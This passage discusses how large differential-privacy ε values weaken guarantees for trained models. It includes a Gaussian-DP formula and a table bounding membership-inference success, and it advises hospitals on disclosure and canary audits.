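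The case against a large ε starts with how much it permits. An ε of 7, as Desfontaines himself notes, allows a suspicion of 10% to rise above 99%. Developers report increasingly large values, which Steinke and colleagues consider hard to justify on the usual analysis. Patients may hear "differentially private" and assume that a proof protects them, when the real reason for confidence is that known attacks have failed. That reason is fragile, since Mitchell and colleagues found that a new kind of canary exposed leakage that all the older ones had missed.

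As in the emoji example, a large ε can still limit an attacker who has to guess among many possibilities. With an ε of 21 and a negligible δ, the attacker's chance of guessing a random 16-digit number rises from 1 in $10^{16}$ to at most about 1 in 7.6 million. An ε of 42 gives no limit even for a number this long.

A single ε can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. According to Hu and colleagues, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers report μ, or the full set of ε and δ pairs that an algorithm satisfies. Either can be converted into the risk from a particular attack. If the noise follows the Gaussian curve exactly, an attacker's highest possible true positive rate is

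$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number from a standard bell curve is below z. With δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can detect at most these shares of members:

| Proven ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | more than 99.9% | 25% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 87% |

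The two limits differ because only very rare outputs have a privacy loss close to ε. DP-SGD often has a curve close to the Gaussian one, so a model with an ε of 8 may have a much more useful guarantee than that value implies. The developer has to calculate the curve for the actual training procedure, since ε and δ alone do not determine it.

At an ε of 20, even the better limit allows an attacker to detect most members. A hospital that publishes a model with this guarantee is relying mainly on the noise working better in practice than anyone has proved. Desfontaines is right that this is preferable to a method with no noise and no proof, but the hospital should tell its patients whether its evidence of privacy comes mainly from a proof or from testing attacks. It should also audit the model with canaries at least as unusual as its most unusual patients' records.
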